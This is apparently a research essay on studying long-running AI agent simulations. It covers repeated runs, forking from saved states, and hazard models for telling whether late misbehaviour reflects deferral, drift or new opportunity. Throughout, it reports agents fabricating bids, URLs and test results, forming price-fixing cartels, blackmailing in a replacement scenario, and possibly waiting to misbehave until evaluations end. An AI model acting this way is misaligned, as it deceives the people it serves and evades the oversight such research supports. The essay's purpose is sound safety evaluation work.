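Researchers could test this directly by giving the same task to several copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro with empty notes and to several with the notes from the shop competition. The model would be the main cause if most of the copies with empty notes blamed the system within two weeks, and the history would be the main cause if only the copies with the old notes did. Bringing the village's own Gemini out of retirement would not answer the question, because retired agents return with their memory intact.

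The team has carried out a few partial reruns. In the original gaming competition, agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games. When the team repeated the goal without the shared chat, each agent stayed with the game it started with. This is a clear case of path dependence, but we can't use it to estimate how much the original competition would vary by chance, because the team had changed the conditions.

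### Five runs of a vending machine

In Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times from the same $500 starting balance, and the results show how misleading a single run could have been. The scores below are from February 2025 and are now only of historical interest, but they still show the spread between runs. Net worth is cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock.

| Model | Mean final net worth | Worst run | Runs that increased net worth |
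|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 3 of 5 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 4 of 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 1 of 5 |

The paper shows the best runs only in a graph, but a minimum for Sonnet's best run can be calculated from the table. Two of Sonnet's runs finished at or below $500, one of them at $476, so the other three must have averaged at least $3,370 for the mean to be $2,218. The best run therefore finished with at least seven times as much as the worst.

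Sonnet's mean was more than double o3-mini's, yet o3-mini made money more often. Pairing each Sonnet run with each o3-mini run gives 25 possible single-run comparisons. At least eight of them pair a failed Sonnet run with a successful o3-mini run, so a team that ran each model once would have had at least a 32% chance of ranking o3-mini higher. In an even more extreme case, one Gemini 1.5 Flash run did well, and the other four failed within a few days without selling anything.

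In its best run, Sonnet tracked its stock and noticed that it sold more at weekends. In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, it decided that the business had failed, announced its closure, and then reported the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. A report based on only the first run would have described Sonnet's behavior very differently from one based on only the second.

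Most failures across the replicates also began the same way. A supplier gave an expected delivery date, and the agent tried to restock that morning, before the goods had arrived. This produced an error, which the agent could have fixed by waiting a few hours. Its response varied between models and between runs. Claude 3.5 Haiku concluded that a supplier had cheated it and wrote to him every day, shortening its notice of legal action from 30 days to one second. In the full log, the threats can be traced to a delivery that Haiku had checked for only once, too early. Without that history, a threat at message 1,460 of 2,000 would look like sinister misbehaviour that emerged late in the run.

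Even a collapse may be temporary. By message 245, Gemini 2.0 Flash had announced that its business had failed, and more than 700 messages later it was still pleading for something to do. Around message 1,081 it noticed the date on an old email, worked out that its goods had arrived, and started selling again. A researcher who had stopped the run at message 1,000 would have recorded the collapse as permanent.

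Five runs still leave the failure rate very uncertain. Two failures in five runs give a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 85% for the true rate. The human baseline is even weaker because it comes from one person, who played for five hours and finished with $844. Backlund and Petersson expect people to vary much less than the models, but they acknowledge that they cannot show this with a single player.

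### Did the agents fail when their memory filled up?

Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input alone cannot explain late failures. If agents broke down because their context window had filled, every replicate should run into trouble at about that point. But across nine models, the correlation between the average day a model stopped selling and the average day its 30,000-token memory filled was only 0.167. Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its memory filled.

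The conclusion is reasonable, but the correlation adds almost no support for it. The correlation depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and did not fill its memory until day 111. Without that model, the correlation rises to about 0.81 among the remaining eight. Even this does not show that full memory causes failure, because an agent that uses many messages per simulated day will fill its memory in fewer days and tend to reach every other milestone sooner too.

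Nine averages are not enough to answer a question about individual runs. A better test would compare when the memory filled with when the run failed, within each of the 45 runs and in messages instead of days, to see whether failures cluster after the memory fills. Backlund and Petersson also varied memory size directly, giving GPT-4o mini memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The agents with larger memories did worse, and performance declined even with the smallest. The amount of text in the prompt may well matter, but there is no sign that performance breaks down at the point when the window fills.

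### Newer scores and the first misbehaviour rates

Vending-Bench 2 scores models by mean final bank balance instead of net worth, so its results are hard to compare with the older ones. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 set a record with a mean of $11,182.

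Press accounts disagree about what the $11,181.87 figure measures. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes it to a competition between agents. TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarises another outlet's article, reports it as the average of five solo runs and gives about $7,000 for Opus 5 in the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena. TechRepublic probably confused the two results. GPT-5.6 Sol came first in that Arena round with about $7,400, but unless the round averaged several runs, a lead of about $400 is no evidence that it is better than Opus 5 at running a vending business.

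A mean also hides the variation between runs, which is what a safety researcher most needs to see. Five balances near $11,000 could have the same mean as a mix of large profits and bankruptcies. The balance doesn't measure conduct either, and TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids while setting the record.

The most useful replicates for studying conduct come from other simulations that Andon Labs runs internally. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. A single run cannot provide such rates of misbehaviour, but these estimates are still rough. The 95% confidence intervals are 43% to 95% for Fable 5 and 10% to 65% for Opus 4.8, and Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.10 for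 the difference. The 12 runs may also have covered more than one kind of simulation, in which case they are not strict replicates.

Suppose, though, that the observed rates are exactly right and that Andon Labs had run each model once. It would have had a 50% chance of seeing only Fable 5 form a cartel, an 8% chance of seeing only Opus 4.8 form one, and a 42% chance of seeing both models do the same thing.

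### Restarting from the middle of a run

Repeated runs from the beginning show how much histories vary, but not when a particular run changed course. To find that point, a researcher can fork the run by starting many copies from a saved state, as in the side-by-side comparison of an old and a new model. The saved state has to include the agent's notes and recent messages, the scaffold's settings, the files and bank balances, and any undelivered emails.

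The shop agent first lied on day 70. To test whether its history made the lie more likely, a researcher could start ten copies from each of its saved states on days 0, 30 and 60, and watch each copy for 15 days. If the chance of a first lie were a constant 1% a day, about 14% of the copies would lie in that time, whichever state they came from. If instead one of the ten copies lied from day 0, one from day 30 and eight from day 60, Fisher's exact test would give p = 0.005 for the difference between the day 0 and day 60 groups. Something between day 30 and day 60 would then probably have made a lie much more likely, and starting more copies from days 40 and 50 would help show when it happened.

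The researcher could then look for the cause by editing the day-60 state. If removing one note about a successful bluff brought the rate back to one in ten, the note would be a likely cause. Drift or a new opportunity could also raise the rate, so a rise alone would not show that the agent had been waiting.

Ten forks from day 60 share the same first 60 days, so their agreement shows only what tends to follow from that history. Similarly, if we copied the urn with 82 red balls out of 102, nearly all the copies would stay mostly red, but even a thousand copies wouldn't show how often a new urn becomes mostly red. Estimating the model's propensity requires fresh starts, ideally with forks from several of them.

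### The bacteria that learned to eat citrate

Biologists have done this experiment on a far larger scale than any agent study. In 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestral strain. Their flasks contained glucose, which they fed on, and citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. Every 500 generations, the laboratory froze a sample of each population that it could later revive.

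After some 31,000 generations, more than a decade of daily transfers to fresh flasks, only one of twelve populations had begun to grow on citrate. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, set out two explanations. The ability might have come from a single very rare mutation that could have occurred at any time in any population. Or it might have needed earlier mutations, harmless or useful themselves, that made the final step possible in this population.

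The two explanations predict different results when evolution restarts from the frozen samples. If the mutation was just rare, bacteria from every period should have the same small chance of gaining the ability. If it depended on earlier mutations, only bacteria from the later samples should gain it. The team ran three sets of replays.

| Replay experiment | Restarted populations | Populations that gained the ability |
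|---|---|---|
| First | 72 | 4 |
| Second | 340 | 5 |
| Third | 2,800 | 8 |

All 17 successes came from bacteria frozen at generation 20,000 or later. The team also tested about 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor and found no citrate users. The third experiment fell just short of statistical significance by itself, but the three together strongly favoured the explanation that citrate use depended on earlier changes.

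Only about one in 190 replays succeeded across the three experiments, even though many of the restarted populations already carried the groundwork. At that rate, a team would need about 560 copies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, so ten clean forks of an agent run would provide little information about an event this rare.

The replays were also limited to one set of conditions. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) grew the bacteria with citrate as nearly their only food. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, with the first necessary changes appearing in as few as 12 generations. History mattered in Lenski's flasks, but the long delay also reflected how little pressure there was to use citrate. Similarly, an offence that takes an agent months to commit under one prompt might appear within an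 afternoon under another.

The bacteria's new ability appeared late, depended on earlier events and could not have appeared at the start, even though the bacteria had no plan and were not withholding it.

### Resampling a model's reasoning

Forking is much easier when the whole history is a piece of text. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) do this in *Thought Branches*, with one answer instead of one season. A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers. They cut that text after a chosen sentence and have the model rewrite the rest many times. Then they have it rewrite the chosen sentence as well, and compare the two sets of endings. The difference measures how much that sentence influenced the outcome.

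One of their cases is a test in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that it faces replacement and finds material it could use for blackmail. Models that choose blackmail often write sentences about self-preservation first, but resampling showed that these sentences had little effect on whether the model went on to blackmail anyone. Someone reading a single transcript would naturally take them as the motive. Similarly, in a long simulation run, a striking diary entry from the day before an offence may have had little effect on it.

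Three further findings are relevant to editing an agent's memory in a fork. First, sentences that researchers wrote and inserted had small and unstable effects compared with sentences the model had produced. A researcher testing the effect of a note should therefore prefer notes that agents wrote in other copies. Second, when the team removed an important planning statement, the model often wrote it again, and the full effect appeared only when they kept removing it. Deleting one entry from an agent's notes may fail for the same reason. Third, a hint in the prompt could gradually shape the reasoning without the model ever mentioning it, and its influence remained in that text after the hint was gone, a process that has far more opportunity to occur over months of notes.

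So far, the method covers only minutes of text, with no customers, colleagues or news. It shows that forks can overturn a convincing reading of one transcript, but not that months of history work the same way as a page of reasoning.

### What prevents an exact fork

The first obstacle to rerunning a simulation from a saved state is the internet, because a copy started in October from a state saved in August will find October's news. Akkil and colleagues can switch off the live feeds in Emergence World, and they write that this makes experiments repeatable under identical conditions apart from variation in the model. Doing so also removes some of the realism they built the town to provide. Even in the original version of Vending-Bench, which seems self-contained, the agent searched the real web, and another model wrote the suppliers' replies using information about real companies. Runs from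 different months could therefore differ for reasons other than chance.

Other people's replies are harder to recreate than web pages. Researchers can replay recorded emails to a copy of the agent, but once the copy writes something the original did not, they have no real reply to give it. A model could play the correspondents, as in Vending-Bench, but the results would then depend partly on that model.

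Companies also retire models. Akkil and colleagues plan to name the closest available successor when this happens to a model they used. This helps someone who wants to build a similar town, but a successor is a new condition and cannot show what the old model would have done. A team that intends to fork a run has to do it while the provider still serves the model, so it needs to save states throughout the run and set aside money for the forks.

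The saved state may also be incomplete. Some providers hide a model's reasoning or release only a summary. AI Village's search for deliberate deception, for example, covered 109,000 such summaries. If the provider passes hidden reasoning from one call to the next, copies without it would start from a slightly different state than the original.

The same prompt can produce different text even with randomness switched off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He, 2025) reports 80 different answers from sending one prompt to a model 1,000 times at the setting that should always choose the most probable token. The answers varied because servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group changes the rounding in the calculations. Researchers therefore can't reconstruct a run exactly from its starting state. This matters much less for forks, which are meant to sample the different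 ways a run could have continued.

Most of these problems are manageable for a simulated town with its feeds switched off, but much less so for AI Village. Yet neither Akkil and colleagues' paper nor Tekofsky's review reports a fork of a multi-week run or a full repeat by an independent team. The closest equivalents are the village's partial reruns under changed conditions and the repeated town runs, though readers have only one town run per configuration. Unpublished forks may exist. Until one is available, explanations of why a particular agent changed in its third month are reconstructions from a single log. Lenski's account of how his bacteria evolved to use citrate would have had the same limitation without frozen samples from which to rerun the experiment.

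## Testing whether late misbehaviour was deferred

Forks can show when a run changed course and which notes mattered. To tell whether the agent had been waiting, a researcher also needs to know how an agent with no plan to wait would have behaved. The simplest such agent has the same chance of a first offence every day.

### A constant hazard as the starting assumption

Suppose a 15-day run contains at least one offence and the hazard is constant at *h* per day. The chance that the agent is still clean after *t* days is e^(−*ht*). Given that the first offence came within the 15 days, the chance that it came after day 10 is

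(e^(−10*h*) − e^(−15*h*)) / (1 − e^(−15*h*)).

If misbehaviour first occurs within 15 days, the probability that it occurs after day 10 is 19% at a constant hazard of 0.1 a day. This probability rises towards a limit of 33% as the hazard falls, because a very rare event is about equally likely to fall on any of the 15 days, and a third of those days come after day 10.

A single run with its first offence in the last third is therefore unremarkable. Under a constant hazard, the probability that three replicates all first offend in the last third is at most (1/3)³, or about 4%, and at a hazard of 0.1 a day it is 0.6%. The 4% limit holds even if the hazard differs between runs, provided it is constant within each.

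The calculation is valid only if the researcher chose the cutoff in advance and reported every replicate. If ten replicates all contain an offence, the chance that at least three of the first offences fall in the last third can be as high as 70%, so reporting only those three would be misleading.

If misbehaviour came late in all three of three runs, that would be good evidence that the hazard rises over time. Drift is one of several possible causes of such a rise.

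### The half-life of an AI agent

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used a constant hazard to explain failure to complete tasks, rather than misbehaviour. His data came from METR, a research organisation that measures agents by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute a person would need for the task. Its success rate then halves with every fixed increase in task length, which gives the agent a half-life. Under this model, the longest task an agent completes 80% of the time should be 0.32 times as long as the longest it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ratio was about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

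Ord revised this view in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the data. The curve's shape parameter *k* is 1 if the hazard is constant, below 1 if it falls and above 1 if it rises. Hamilton's estimate of *k* was below 1 for every model, and mostly around 0.6. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that agents probably become less likely to fail as a task continues.

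However, a mixture of constant hazards can look like a falling hazard, as Ord had warned in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose that half of a set of replicates have a 20% chance of a first offence each day and the other half have a 1% chance. Among replicates that are still clean, the average chance falls from 10.5% on day 1 to 1.9% on day 15, even though no agent has changed, because most of the high-risk replicates have already offended. The same effect could hide a real rise in the hazard when a researcher pools replicates with different tendencies.

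*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that one cannot tell from METR's success curves whether the hazard falls within a task, and proposes using repeated runs to find out. Suppose an agent gets through *t* minutes of a task of difficulty *Z* with probability exp(−*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*), where *s* is a constant. Two independent runs then both succeed with probability exp(−2*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*), the same probability that one run has of completing an equally difficult task 2^(1/*k*) times as long. If the hazard is constant (*k* = 1), two runs should both succeed at 30-minute tasks as often as one run succeeds at hour-long tasks. If both succeed more often than that, the hazard rises within the task.

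In the older of METR's two public datasets, all five of the most capable models showed a rising hazard on this test. In the newer one, three of five did, but the result disappeared when the analysis was limited to tasks with measured human times. Zhao also notes that difficulty may simply grow faster than human time does. The work is a one-author preprint, AI tools did much of the mathematics, and it concerns failure at tasks rather than misconduct. It is relevant to long simulations because researchers who had good data and agreed on the curve still disagreed about whether the hazard was rising.

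The logs of long simulations show when an offence happened, which is an advantage over METR's data. Those data record only whether an agent succeeded at a task of a given length, so Zhao has to assume that a long task begins like a short one. In a simulation, researchers can observe the first 15 days of a 30-day run directly. Those days may still differ from a 15-day run if the agents know how long they have, and they would differ if an agent was waiting to misbehave.

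### Counting opportunities instead of days

A hazard per day can mislead when opportunities are unevenly spread. Suppose an agent has two chances to cheat in the first half of a run and eight in the second, and cheats twice. If it was equally likely to cheat at every chance, both offences would fall in the second half with probability

(8 × 7) / (10 × 9) = 62%.

Assuming that each offence was equally likely to fall in either half gives a 25% probability that both came late. If the agent had instead had eight chances to offend early and two late, that probability would be only 2%, and the late timing would be much better evidence that something about the agent or its situation had changed.

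The researcher has to define an opportunity to misbehave before counting how many an agent had. In Akkil and colleagues' towns, an agent can steal credits only from someone close by, and a theft takes everything the victim has, up to ten credits. Every agent starts with three credits, so the first thefts can bring in only three, while a later victim may have ten. Counting both as the same kind of opportunity could make an agent look patient when it only wanted more money.

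One agent might ignore a three-credit theft because it isn't worth the risk, and another because getting caught would spoil a larger theft later. Only the second is deferring. Both would steal for the first time when a richer victim appeared, and their action logs could be identical. If they learned that no richer victim would ever come, the first would still decline the small theft, but the second would no longer have a reason to hold back.

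Once the opportunities are defined, standard survival methods can handle them. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) studies when an agent first makes a claim that ends its episode, which can last up to 20 steps. An agent that never claims counts as censored at step 20, not as one that never would have. The analysis uses the equation

log(*h*ᵢ(*t*) / (1 − *h*ᵢ(*t*))) = α*ₜ* + **X**ᵢβ,

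where *h*ᵢ(*t*) is the chance that agent *i* claims at step *t* if it has not done so before. The term α*ₜ* allows the hazard to take any shape over time, and **X**ᵢ holds the agent's model and experimental conditions. A long simulation could use the same equation with each opportunity as a step and add the size of the potential gain. With one run per condition, though, it would have too few first offences to estimate much.

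### Why lateness hardly separates waiting from drift

An agent that waits to misbehave will usually do so late, but so will many agents that drift. Suppose the probability that an agent's first offence comes late is 0.9 if it waited, 0.8 if it drifted and 0.33 if its risk of misbehaving stayed constant. These numbers and the initial probabilities in the table are invented for illustration, and the table ignores other causes.

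| Cause | Chance of a late first offence | Probability before the run | Probability after a late first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0.90 | 5% | 8% |
| Drift | 0.80 | 45% | 63% |
| Constant hazard | 0.33 | 50% | 29% |

Late onset in one run favours waiting over a constant hazard by a factor of 2.7, but favours waiting over drift by a factor of only 1.1. If three out of three runs showed late onset, these factors would rise to 20 and 1.4. If the agents were waiting, a researcher who looked only at lateness would need about 63 replicates, on average, to favour waiting over drift by ten to one.

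Nobody has measured how often drift produces a late first offence, and the strength of the evidence depends heavily on that figure. If drift usually took hold within days, it might produce a late first offence only 40% of the time, and lateness would then favour waiting over drift by a factor of just over 2. But some drift is slow, so a researcher would need to know how quickly agents drift in the setting being studied.

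More replicates of the same length cannot show whether late misbehaviour comes from accumulated history or from the approaching end of the run. On day 12 of every 15-day run, an agent has 12 days of history and three days left, so no statistical model can separate the two influences. If agents in some replicates expect a 15-day run and agents in others expect a 30-day run, misbehaviour caused by drift should begin at about the same time in both groups, while misbehaviour deferred until near the end should begin later in the longer runs.

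### Games with a known last round

Researchers have tested how models respond to a known ending, but in games that last minutes instead of weeks. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players earn three points each if both cooperate and one each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns five and the other gets nothing. A player can retaliate against a defection in any round except the last.

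Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and stayed above 54% through round 9, but never cooperated in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds, and GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at any point.

Gemini's pattern is much better evidence of waiting than a first offence in the last third of a run. Drift could reduce cooperation gradually, but it would be unlikely to eliminate cooperation in exactly the round when defection can no longer be punished. Affonso also reports that Gemini 3 models' reasoning often mentioned trust and reputation through round 9, then switched to words such as "defect".

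This still isn't deferred misbehaviour in the sense that worries safety researchers. The rules allow a player to defect, so it is doubtful that defecting is misbehaviour. The pattern also doesn't require a plan made in round 1, because the model could work out separately in each round that cooperating is worthwhile while more rounds remain. Whether or not the model planned ahead, the result would be much the same for someone who relies on the agent.

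Other experiments varied or hid the ending. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when chance decided whether another round followed than when it knew the number of rounds. Smaller models did not respond to the difference. None of the models defected in the last round the way a purely strategic player would, so a model can be sensitive to the time remaining without exploiting the final round.

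In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), the players saw the current round number but not how many rounds there would be. Cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the fifteenth and final round. The paper's first version had wrongly described the length as random, with an upper limit that the players knew. The correction changes the interpretation because cooperation in the last round is surprising only if a player knows it is the last. Anyone studying deferral in a long run needs an exact record of what the agents knew about its length.

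These experiments used different games and models, so we can't attribute the differences in their results to what the players knew about the ending. They do show that researchers can feasibly run an experiment that varies what agents are told about the time left.

### Four fork tests

Researchers can apply the same idea to forks of a long run. The table lists four proposed tests and the result to expect under each cause. The tests are for cases where the original agent committed a late offence and the researchers have saved states from before it.

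| Test | New opportunity | Drift | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a fresh copy, with no history, in the late situation | Offends | Rarely offends | Offends if the model had the aim from the start |
| Give a copy from early in the run the late opportunity | Offends | Rarely offends | Offends if this was the chance it was waiting for |
| Remove selected memories from a late copy | Still offends | Offends less if those notes drove the change | Offends less if the notes held the plan |
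| Tell late copies different things about the time remaining | Little difference | Little difference | Holds off if it expects a better chance later |

The first two tests can distinguish drift from the other causes, but not opportunity from waiting. An agent with no plan and an agent that has waited for weeks may both take a valuable chance as soon as they see it. Deleting the notes in the memory test would remove both an accumulated habit and a written plan, so that test can distinguish drift from waiting only if somebody reads the deleted notes.

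The most direct way to test whether the agent was waiting to misbehave is to change what it expects. If the shop agent passed up a chance to cheat a small supplier on day 20, researchers could restart it from that morning and tell some copies that the shop will close tomorrow and others that it will stay open for a year with a growing credit limit. All the copies would have the same history and the same opportunity. If the copies that expect to close cheat much more often, the agent was holding back because of what it expected to happen later. With ten copies in each group, Fisher's exact test would give p = 0.02 if eight cheated in one group and two in the other, but p = 0.18 if the split were seven to three.

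A null result would mean little if the agent did not believe the message that the shop would close tomorrow, so the researchers should check whether its honest behaviour changes as well. An agent that expects to close should stop ordering stock and perhaps discount what it has. The message could also make an agent cheat because it has become careless or desperate. To help separate recklessness from calculation, the researchers could tell another group that the shop will close but that the owner will audit every transaction afterwards.

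The nearest published case is *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026), which used prompts to induce misaligned aims in agents. In later sessions, the agents attempted the resulting act in 72% of replays when the opportunity was present and 32% when it was not. The four tests have not yet been tried on unprompted misbehaviour in a run lasting weeks.

### Notes, reasoning and motive

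A fork test infers an agent's motive from its behaviour, but sometimes the agent states its motive. Because the model retains nothing between calls, a plan that lasts for weeks must either be recorded or be worked out again each time. A note on day 20 that reads "do not cheat anyone until the credit limit rises" would be strong evidence that the agent was waiting. Finding no such note would be much weaker evidence that it wasn't, because a model with a stable aim could reach the same conclusion on every call without writing it down.

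Researchers also need to know when the note was written, because agents rewrite their memories. An agent that commits an unplanned fraud might later describe it as the result of a long strategy. Researchers therefore need every earlier version of the memory, not just the final one.

Reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before it acts, are less reliable than they look. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a seemingly clear case, in which an agent in the last round of a three-round game reasoned that defecting was best because no rounds remained. But *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an OpenAI model that noted a 75% chance of the game ending after each round and then cooperated to build trust. A search for references to time would have found both traces, though only the first agent acted on the thought. Resampling has also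 shown that sentences about self-preservation can precede blackmail without much influencing it.

The AI Village team made the largest search for stated intent in any of the runs described so far. Tekofsky reports that the team reviewed 109,000 summaries of its agents' reasoning for signs of deliberate deception. It found 64 cases, about one in 1,700, in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so, for example by reporting fake URLs or actions it had never taken.

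This is good evidence that the agents sometimes lied knowingly. But one in 1,700 doesn't measure how often they deceived people, because many summaries concern moments when the agent had nothing to lie about, and agents also made false claims without stating any intention to deceive. For instance, o3 generated placeholder data and later forgot that it was fake. Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests when it had done only a fraction of them.

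An agent's reasoning shows deferral only if the agent recognises a chance to misbehave and rejects it in favour of a later one. An agent that thinks "I'll make up a link" and immediately does so intends to deceive, but not to wait. A search for fabrication could miss deferral, because an agent that decides to stay honest for now has fabricated nothing. The same 109,000 summaries could be searched again for rejected opportunities, although a summary may leave out the reason for rejecting one.

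### Agents that are playing a part

Even an agent's explicit plan to wait may come from its instructions. In Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues told Blackbox, the town's intelligence specialist, to gather secrets, turn them into leverage and "stay several moves ahead". If Blackbox had written in its diary that it was biding its time, it would have been following those instructions. Anchor's role was to create productive conflict, and the suggested methods included physical confrontations.

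The arson tool's description also says to use it only if the agent's "character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which a model could easily take as a cue to play a villain. Forks with neutral role descriptions and a plainer tool description would show how much the wording contributes to the offences. If the offences continued in those forks, role-play would be a less convincing explanation.

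Agents may also believe that their situation isn't real. Tekofsky reports that by late 2025 AI Village's agents more often assumed they were in training or an evaluation. Gemini 3 Pro reasoned, "It's Day 274, December 31st, 2025 in this simulation", although the village's emails were reaching real people. Such a belief makes conduct harder to interpret, because an agent that misbehaved may have thought it could do no harm, and one that behaved well may have been trying to pass a test.

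An offence committed in role-play is a poor guide to how the model would behave under other instructions. It can still cause harm, since an agent that plays a fraudster with a real bank account can steal real money.

### Nine clean days in the Claude town

Of the five towns in Emergence World, the one run by Claude agents looks most like a case of deferral. All its flagged deceptions, which Akkil and colleagues put at about six episodes, fell on the last eight of the 17 calendar dates in the log.

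If the six episodes were independent and equally likely on any date, the chance that all of them would fall on the last eight of the 17 dates would be (8/17)⁶, or about 1%. But if the first false plea for credits led to the others, there was only one independent event, and its chance of falling on those dates was 8/17, or 47%. The record is therefore strong evidence of a change if the episodes were independent, but no evidence if the first led to the rest. The case for a change would also be weaker if the classifier missed a deception in the first nine days.

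Opportunity may also explain the timing, because an agent can falsely claim to have no credits only when it asks for help. The share of pleas that were false on each date would show whether agents became less honest or just asked more often. The agents who ran declared experiments in spreading false claims may have thought they were doing good science, because the town adopted a rule on its first day that public research claims must be testable, and its laws later rewarded such experiments.

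The other agent that began misbehaving late is Kade, a Claude agent in the mixed town whose offences on day 10 look like retaliation against the arsonist Flora. Researchers could test this explanation by taking a copy of Kade from day 1 and having it find its home burned down.

The remaining towns show little sign of agents holding back. On the first date, the classifier flagged 14 actions in the Gemini town and 51 in the Grok town. The Gemini town's daily average rose from 37 flags over the first eight dates to 80 over the last nine. These raw counts include attempts and mere mentions of crimes, but they still look like escalation rather than late onset.

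The Grok and GPT-5-mini towns died out within a week, so their records are censored. The days after that can't be counted as free of misbehaviour, and the agents who died might not have behaved like the survivors in other towns. An agent running out of energy has more reason to steal credits and is also about to disappear from the record, so leaving out the dead agents could remove those under the most pressure to offend.

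Akkil and colleagues hope that early data could predict how a long run will end, because the towns' outcomes had separated within the first week. This might work for drift, which leaves traces as it builds up, but it would work badly for an agent that is waiting to misbehave, because such an agent has a reason to make its first week look like everyone else's.

None of this is direct evidence that an agent waited. But Akkil and colleagues do not report searching for plans to wait, and the AI Village review looked for a different intention. Andon Labs told its radio agents that, as far as they knew, they would broadcast forever, so they had no ending to wait for, though they could have waited for something else, such as more money. Evidence of waiting may exist in logs that nobody has checked for it, or in another team's run. Based on what these projects have published, drift, provocation and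 new opportunities explain the late misbehaviour at least as well as deferral does.

### Why a clean short run cannot exclude deferral

The strength of the evidence from a clean run depends on the kind of misbehaviour it is meant to rule out. A model with a constant hazard of 0.1 a day has a 22% chance of completing 15 days without an offence. A clean run is therefore about 4.5 times as likely from an honest model, and further clean replicates would soon make the constant-hazard model very unlikely.

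Suppose a model will commit fraud only after 60 days, when it expects to control a large budget. It is as likely as an honest model to produce a clean 15-day run, so a clean run does not distinguish them. Ten clean replicates would not distinguish them either, because both models would produce all ten. Even 59 clean runs would put a 5% upper limit only on the chance of an offence in the first 15 days, and no limit on the chance of one later.

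Extending the run to 60 days would expose this model only if the large budget arrived. If it never did, the model might remain honest for years. A short run could expose it by offering a convincing version of the same budget on day 3. So a clean record is evidence against deferral only to the extent that the agent believed it had a chance to misbehave that was worth taking and expected no better one.

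## Dividing a limited budget between longer runs and more runs

A researcher needs long runs to catch an agent that waits before it misbehaves, and many runs to see how much the outcome depends on early chance events, but few teams can pay for both.

### What runs cost

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project from February 2026 that cost just under $20,000. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked for two weeks, reading 2 billion tokens and writing 140 million. The money paid for only one run, and Carlini changed the conditions during it. Near the end, for example, he introduced stricter tests because the agents kept breaking old features when they added new ones.

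In spring 2026, Kapoor and colleagues published an App Store test, the first from CRUX, their project for evaluations of this kind. Of the test's $1,000 cost, $25 paid for the work itself and the rest paid for checking on Apple's review. The agent checked every five minutes for ten days, or about 2,900 times, at 34 cents per check. Partway through, it began handing the checks to subagents and keeping shorter memory files, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the higher rate, ten days would have cost $8,400. A replicate in which the agent never made these changes could cost eight times as much as the original.

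Short tasks are far cheaper than long simulations. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Researchers can also study misconduct cheaply. *SpecBench* (2026), for example, measures how often coding agents pass a test without doing what the task intended. *StoreBench* (2026) combines short tasks with a simulated year of running a shop.

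| Project | Date | Runs | Cost of model use | Average per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler (Carlini) | February 2026 | 1 | Just under $20,000 | $20,000 |
| App Store test (Kapoor and colleagues) | Spring 2026 | 1 | About $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues) | 2026 | 21,730 | About $40,000 | $1.84 |
| *SpecBench* | May 2026 | 2,046 | $38,904 | $19 |
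| *StoreBench* | October 2026 | About 750 | At least $16,000 | $21 |

The leaderboard team spent twice what the compiler cost and got more than 20,000 separate attempts, but none ran long enough to show what an agent does after two weeks.

AI Village costs on the order of $10,000 a month in computing and infrastructure, according to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* (AI Village, 16 June 2026). The agents worked four hours each weekday at the time, so an hour cost about $115. A later copy of AI Village's FAQ gives eight hours a day and the same monthly cost, but it still describes a 20-hour week elsewhere, so the cost may also be out of date. If the hourly cost hasn't changed, the village now costs about $20,000 a month.

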